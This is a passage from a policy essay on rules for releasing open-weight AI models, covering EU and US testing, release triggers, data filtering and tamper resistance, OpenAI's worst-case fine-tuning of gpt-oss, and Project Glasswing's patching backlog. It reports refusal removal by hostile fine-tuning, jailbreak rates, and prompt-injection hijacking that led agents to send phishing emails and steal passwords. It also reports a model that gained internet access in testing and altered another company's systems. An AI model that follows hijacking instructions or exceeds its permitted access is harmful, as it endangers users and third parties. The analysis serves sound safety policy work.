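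The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, used nearly four times the threshold. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

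Above that threshold, providers of both open and closed models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the models, because developers can hardly monitor these models after release.

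The European rules don't require a provider to get approval before it publishes a model. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

The American programme is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury and two security agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A draft in May had allowed 90 days. The final order also rules out mandatory licensing or approval, according to Tech Policy Press.

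The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials told American AI companies that the programme would not test their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to unnamed sources (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

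Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticised the exclusion in Tech Policy Press. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that deciding to publish a model should not exempt it from the tests a closed version would face.

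He would also ban models that fail, because a ban could cover Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, making the weights harder for ordinary users to obtain and run. He thinks the United States has given up bargaining power, because it could have made testing a condition of access to its market and used this to bring China into a joint arrangement.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that this summer's incidents involved closed models, whose developers control the safeguards and the servers. It opposes a "federal review queue" for every model with downloadable weights. But the difference in control seems to support MacCarthy, because a poor test does less harm when the provider can still withdraw the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for open weights. The objection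 to a queue is stronger against testing thousands of small models than against testing the few near the frontier.

It is also unclear how voluntary the American programme is. MacCarthy says it is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, describing the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. The June order explicitly states that the framework does not authorise this.

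### Calendar and condition triggers

Any rule about timing can require a model's release before the necessary safeguards are ready, or delay it after they are ready. A rule based on a schedule risks both errors because the schedule is set without regard to whether the safeguards are ready. A rule that requires release once the safeguards are ready avoids both errors only if the test for readiness is accurate and someone runs it promptly.

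The table compares three hypothetical models whose safeguards become ready 3, 9 and 20 months after launch. The calendar trigger requires release 12 months after launch. The condition trigger uses a perfect test that takes two months. A law could also combine the triggers by requiring release at the later or the earlier of the two dates.

| Safeguards ready | Calendar trigger | Condition trigger | Later of the two | Earlier of the two |
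|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 12, 9 months late | Month 5, 2 months late | Month 12, 9 months late | Month 5, 2 months late |
| Month 9 | Month 12, 3 months late | Month 11, 2 months late | Month 12, 3 months late | Month 11, 2 months late |
| Month 20 | Month 12, 8 months early | Month 22, 2 months late | Month 22, 2 months late | Month 12, 8 months early |

The condition trigger does best here because its test is perfect in this example. If the test wrongly passed the last model in month 6, release would come 14 months early, which is worse than under the calendar. If the test were too strict for any model to pass, all three would stay closed permanently. The calendar has a smaller range of errors, and a business can plan around it.

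The Manhattan Institute's trade, with regular releases once models pass an evaluation, is close to the "later" rule. It protects best against early release but is less predictable, since a model that fails the evaluation will miss its release date. The "earlier" rule guarantees nobody waits beyond month 12, but it requires publishing the most dangerous model before its safeguards exist.

The two errors also differ in the harm they cause. Late release causes losses that build up each month and stop when the weights come out. Early release may do no harm, or it may enable an attack whose damage nobody can reverse. This favours the condition trigger for models that could help to make biological weapons. For models whose likely misuse is limited, such as writing spam, the predictability of a calendar trigger probably justifies an occasional early release.

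When other developers release their models, an early release does less harm and a late one does more. Recent estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, by the time an American model is published after 12 months, people will usually be able to download something about as capable, so publishing it will add little danger. Making release conditional on safeguards matters most for a model that no open-weight developer has matched, or if Chinese companies stop publishing their models.

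### A gate that may never open

The strongest reason to distrust a condition trigger is that the people who control it may have little incentive to approve models. Officials who approve a model that later helps in an attack will face public hearings, but they will rarely hear from the researchers who could have used a harmless model they held back. Medicines regulators face the same imbalance when they decide whether to approve a drug.

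Companies that profit from closed models will also help write the tests, and the early winners of a partial reform often resist completing it. Third Way, an American think tank that supports mandatory review before release, warns that politicised decisions could also err in the other direction, by letting more dangerous models onto the market.

No test can prove that users will never find a harmful use for a model. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough for any form of openness. They see keeping those models closed as responsible policy, but someone who wants a duty to release models in order to spread power would think the duty had failed.

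A legal duty to publish model weights complicates safety testing because it gives a developer that would rather not give away its most valuable product a reason to fail, whereas a developer that wants to publish has a reason to pass. The unwilling developer could neglect the safeguards that would make the weights publishable, or report every doubtful result as a danger. A law could discourage this by attaching a consequence to failure, such as a duty to offer hosted access on regulated terms until the model passes.

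Published thresholds would help address the concern about officials. The American threshold is classified, so outside researchers can't tell whether it is too strict or too lax. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government establish criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. The criteria for passing could be public too. For example, an agency might announce that a model fails if its help raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work by more than 10 percentage points. The agency could keep the exact tasks secret so that developers can't train the model to appear harmless on them.

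An agency can still raise a published threshold each time a model approaches it, or postpone the test. The law could prevent changes to the threshold by fixing the criteria for each model when training begins, with an exception for newly discovered dangers. It would also need to set a deadline for the test.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a model, and possibly 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to deploy the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

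The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, identified the weakness of this kind of default in another proposed framework. If developers may proceed when the evaluator is late, the safeguard depends on the evaluator having enough staff and adequate tools. An understaffed agency would let models through without anyone judging them safe. This is tolerable for a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw once the evaluation is complete, but open weights cannot be recalled after release.

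A better deadline for open weights would shift the burden of proof rather than release the model automatically. For the first few months, the developer would have to show that publication was safe. After that, the government would have to convince a judge that a specific danger remained, and renew its case every six months or so. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government from the start and sets a demanding standard. That standard may be too demanding for open weights, because the government would have to foresee a near-term disaster that an unknown person might cause with a copy months later.

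Independent evaluators could reduce both official caution and company influence, provided they have enough access and the developer can't choose or dismiss them. Existing arrangements fall short. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors' access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

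The companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may hesitate to fail the company that hired it. A government evaluator avoids that conflict and can use secret intelligence, but it answers to politicians. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by spring 2026, but it had no permanent legal standing, and the administration had pushed out a new director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

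Congress is considering both independent and government evaluators for AI models. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are roughly five frontier laboratories to cover.

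The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models continue to trail closed models by the same amount of time as they do now, they would match today's best closed models long before then.

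## Can safeguards survive the release of weights?

Waiting for safeguards makes sense only if someone can build safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. Refusals trained into a model do not survive publication, because anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply.

Researchers have responded by trying to make refusals harder to remove. They have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that it can provide little dangerous help even when it stops refusing. The evidence for keeping the knowledge out is much stronger, although it comes from small models and only a few subjects.

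### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards working even after someone tries to remove them by fine-tuning. In TAR, a method Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails.

Papers introducing such defences often reported that they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two groups retested TAR and found that it struggled against fine-tuning and also made the model less fluent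 and less capable at unrelated tasks. The defences probably did worse in these tests partly because developers train against the attacks they have thought of, while attackers can study the finished model and try others.

Hossain and colleagues built a common test to settle such disputes. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, including TAR. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some tampered models would comply with everything but be too damaged to help anyone. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

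None of the 21 models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only safeguards based on refusal. Within those limits, the result is about as clear as any in this field. Other defences might do better, but a regulator has no good reason to accept a developer's claim of tamper resistance without an outside test.

Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, has a similar record. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. This is probably because training applied at the end mostly suppresses what the model learned earlier without removing it. Even harmless fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, and found that further training on ordinary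 encyclopedia text quickly made it ineffective. A company that adapts a published model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the material from scratch, which takes more data and training than restoring suppressed knowledge.

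To test this, O'Brien and colleagues of the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small language model and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

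O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. Experts had written the questions as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Each question had four options, so guessing should give 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46 per cent on the original set. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

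The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. Older defences, which developers add after the main training, failed more than ten times sooner.

Ten thousand steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $410 at the rate of roughly $12 per processor-hour that Upadhyay and colleagues used in their analog proposal. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the question set and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. A state weapons programme already has that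 expertise. Filtering therefore looks most useful against people who know little biology, who are also the most likely to need a model's help.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the abstract came with the question, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. This is reassuring if the document contains a simple fact, but less so if it is a long technical paper that a novice could not follow unaided.

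Filtering also does not reliably change how a model behaves. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as a laboratory technique, but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

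OpenAI's experience with its open-weight model gpt-oss suggests that partly filtering training data does little to limit a model's biology ability. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on all the biology text. The two performed about equally well on biology.

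### How much relearning a filtered model needs

Newer work tries to strengthen filtering by combining it with suppression during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each finished model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

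| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, with little loss of general ability. If this trend continued, frontier models would be far better protected, but it may not hold at that scale, since Kimi K3 is about 2,700 times larger than the largest model in the table. The attacker's work is also tiny in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 0.01 per cent of the text on which the largest model trained.

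These figures seem to contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of training, while Glarou and Jaggi's recovered after about 100,000. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer a hard question about them. The subjects, models and filters also differed. A law that required a model to "resist fine-tuning" would therefore mean little unless it specified the training data, the amount of training and the test of success.

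Even a carefully specified test may mislead. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), rearranging some of the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, without changing its outputs or removing any knowledge, made it relearn more slowly than the strongly filtered one. Slow relearning can thus reflect how the weights are arranged, and a developer could in principle pass a test this way without making its model any safer. The finding covers particular models and one training budget. It doesn't show that filtering is useless, but it makes slow relearning weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

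### Dangerous knowledge in removable modules

Filtering training data requires someone to decide which documents are dangerous, and it makes the model worse for legitimate users too, such as a laboratory developing vaccines. A developer could train one full model and one filtered model, but would have to pay for two training runs.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each dangerous subject. Training on a virology paper mostly adjusts the virology module and often leaves the general weights unchanged. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the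 model.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject almost as well as never training on it, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Models with deleted modules also resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method recovered nearly all its knowledge of the subject.

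GRAM may also work better than filtering when some data is mislabelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little dangerous text that slips past a filter could create a dangerous capability. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM separated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did. But they removed the labels at random, whereas real mistakes would probably cluster in the difficult cases, such as a paper on vaccines that also explains how a virus spreads.

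In a separate series of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But the larger models still contained more knowledge of the removed subject than the smaller ones did. A large enough model could therefore exceed a fixed legal limit on dangerous ability even with the module deleted.

Modular training would suit a release duty because a developer could publish the reduced version and offer the full one to vetted users through its own servers. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei cited this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any model it sells, and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which every commercial assistant needs to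 do. Like filtering, GRAM has to be used from the start of training, so neither method can make a finished model safe to publish. If a release duty relied on these methods, developers would have to know about the duty before they started training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't stop people from modifying a model can still find out how dangerous a modified version would be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then modified the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best training methods.

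The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. One stage rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer expert questions. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

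They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On a set of long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the normal gpt-oss scored zero because it refused them all, and the modified version scored above the human expert baseline. The modified version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit,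 it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.

The cybersecurity training barely helped. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the modified model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than a lack of knowledge about hacking.

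OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

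This is a much better way to test an open-weight model than counting how often the original version refuses. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but did not do the same for its open competitors, so the comparison was probably biased against release, making gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

The model may also have looked safer because the training data was fairly small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and because the tools were simple. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI applied its own standard without external oversight, and that comparing the model with existing ones sets a standard that shifts as those models change. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues accept part of the objection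 about comparison and recommend considering absolute risk as well, because small increases can add up.

A developer that repeated OpenAI's cybersecurity test on a leading open-weight model today would be unlikely to get the same reassuring result. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, without any hostile fine-tuning. The network had no active defenders and differed from the ones OpenAI had used, so the results are not directly comparable.

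### How far safety varies among open models

Developers' choices still affect how safe a published model is in its original form. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI is part of NIST, a government agency. The evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results don't reflect the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

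In CAISI's jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a document or email take over a model working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

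The American averages mix open and closed models, so it's unclear from them how much of the gap comes from openness. But gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, resisted hijacking at least as well as DeepSeek's models. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from how carefully a developer trains its model. NIST had a political reason to favour American products, since it did the evaluation under a White House plan to compare them with Chinese ones, and the Commerce Secretary used the evaluation to declare American dominance.

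Chinese models have since improved in some respects. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, although new attacks developed by CAISI succeeded against it sooner than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated criminal purpose. The Next Web reports that it also refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity and biology set by the safety organisation SaferAI. A high refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on how the tester words the request.

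All these tests use the model's weights as published, so CAISI calls its results for GLM-5.2 only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since its release.

### What a release test could certify today

If a government made publication depend on a test, it would have to choose a claim that the test can support. The table gives the strongest claims that seem defensible for four dangers.

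| Danger | What a test could certify | What it could not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking of a model in use | How well the published version resists known and newly developed attacks | Resistance after a user has fine-tuned it |
| Compliance with harmful requests | How often the published version refuses | That modified copies will refuse |
| Help with biological weapons | That the model stays below a set score after a stated amount of hostile training | Safety against someone with better data or the missing documents |
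| Cyberattacks | That the model fails set tasks even after hostile training | That a model able to do the tasks is safe to publish |

Certification makes the most sense for safeguards against hijacking, because the person running the model wants to keep them working. A business that fine-tunes the model would need to retest it.

For biological weapons, a test could apply OpenAI's method to a filtered or modular model. The evaluator would try to restore the missing knowledge with a stated budget and the best data available, and the model would pass if it still fell short of the threshold. A pass would be good evidence that a novice with less money and worse data would also fail to restore the knowledge. A pass would not show what happens in a real laboratory, since the tests consist mostly of written questions. The evidence for chemical and nuclear weapons is thinner. OpenAI's assessment covered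 chemistry, but most of the tests Wallace and colleagues describe are biological, and the nuclear evidence comes from an 800-million-parameter model's predictions of physics text.

Some dangers have no comparable test yet. OpenAI's worst-case training did not cover self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because OpenAI thought gpt-oss was far from the danger level. A model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions is a matter of behaviour more than knowledge, so filtering probably would not remove it. Further training could strengthen or weaken it.

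Any certificate would also be limited to the attacks available on the day of the test, but publication is permanent. Someone may later find a cheaper way to restore the missing knowledge or connect the model to better tools. An evaluator could allow for this by requiring a margin, such as still passing after ten times the training a likely attacker could afford. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, and filtering hasn't been used long enough to provide an estimate.

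Cybersecurity is the hardest case for a rule that requires safeguards before release. Attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, so removing those skills from a model would remove much of what customers pay for. Roland and colleagues isolated text about cybersecurity in a module, but they measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could carry out an attack. The failures of gpt-oss also suggest that a model gets better at attacks as its general abilities improve. A test can establish that a model is still too weak to do much harm, or no stronger than models people can already download. Once a model is stronger than that, no known change to its weights would make it safe to publish, and the only safeguards worth waiting for are outside the model, such as repairs to the software it could attack.

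## Does a delay before release give defenders time?

Repairing software and setting up other safeguards outside the model take time. A delay before release is useful only if people do this work during the delay. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from cybersecurity, where defenders have lately found flaws much faster than they have fixed them.

### The adaptation argument

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of limiting harm from AI. A government or company can change what models do or who can get them, for example by training a model to refuse requests or keeping its weights private. Or it can leave the models alone and change the society around them, which the paper calls adaptation. The researchers expect controlling models to become harder as training gets cheaper. The computing power for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at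 least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate adaptation with a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving access to secret files. A company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make the attack more likely to fail by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, false documents on the servers make the stolen files less useful. These measures work whether the criminal's model is open or closed, but a company needs time to set them up. They therefore recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model.

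In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that the frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. A terrorist needs only a fixed level, such as enough skill to attack a power grid. A government that tried to stop everyone from ever reaching that level would need increasingly intrusive surveillance and would eventually fail.

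She would instead treat the gap between closed models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when anyone can obtain it. Better forecasting or slowing the capability's spread can lengthen the buffer. She suggests using the time to, among other things, teach the operators of critical infrastructure about AI attacks, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack.

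Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. And she doubts that the approach would work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to such systems.

She was arguing against permanent restrictions and did not discuss a duty to publish weights. Her argument fits a delayed duty well, because she treats wide availability as something to prepare for. It counts against a duty to publish immediately, which would leave no buffer for any capability the developer reached first.

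*America should not imprison frontier AI*, a July 2026 article in The Economist, argues that long delays are dangerous too and that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, it argues, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would cause chaos. The Economist favors a period of evaluation followed by staggered release to trusted institutions.

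A delay is compatible with Toner's argument if it is steady. Suppose closed models gain one unit of capability every three months. If developers publish each model 12 months after its launch, the public still gains one unit every three months, a year later. If regulators hold back every model for two years and then release them all together, the public gains eight units in a day. A calendar trigger avoids such jumps unless someone keeps extending the period. A condition trigger can cause them, because several models may be held back until the same safeguard is ready. But a steady delay doesn't answer The Economist's concern about power, since with a 12-month delay the people with the newest model would always be four units ahead of the public.

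The best-known early delay was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent text. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy in August. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so its safe release is poor evidence that the nine months helped defenders.

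### What Project Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing is a better test, because Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview so defenders could repair important software first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, said in April 2026 that people should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

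Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives no total for how many of these they fixed, though some partners clearly fixed a lot. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic has published fuller figures for its own scans of open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. A Claude model first lists possible flaws. An outside security firm then tries to reproduce each one and writes a report for the maintainers, who have to write and publish a fix, or patch. Some maintainers ask for the reports without the outside check. The table takes its May figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic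 warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and its November figures from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

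Almost seven months after the project began, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent them 3,491 new reports, and they patched 532 flaws. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if no more reports arrived.

The backlog overstates the danger, because many reports describe minor problems or none. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per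 cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that severely.

The number of fixes is also uncertain. VulnCheck found that Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed in November, while the dashboard showed 629. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in the spring, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before people install the patches. Even the higher count doesn't show how many users are safe, because a patch protects only those who install it.

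VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It may be right, but the catalogue is poor evidence about the worst cases, because maintainers often list a flaw only when a patch is ready, and a criminal who exploits an unknown flaw may go unnoticed.

The main limit on repairs seems to be people's time. Anthropic reports that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some asked it to slow down. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they were repairing their own code. But in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, says that most large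 institutions have no system for handling so many findings and nobody clearly responsible for how quickly each gets fixed. Paying more people to check and repair code might therefore help more than extending the delay.

In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers get reports sooner but have to do more of the checking.

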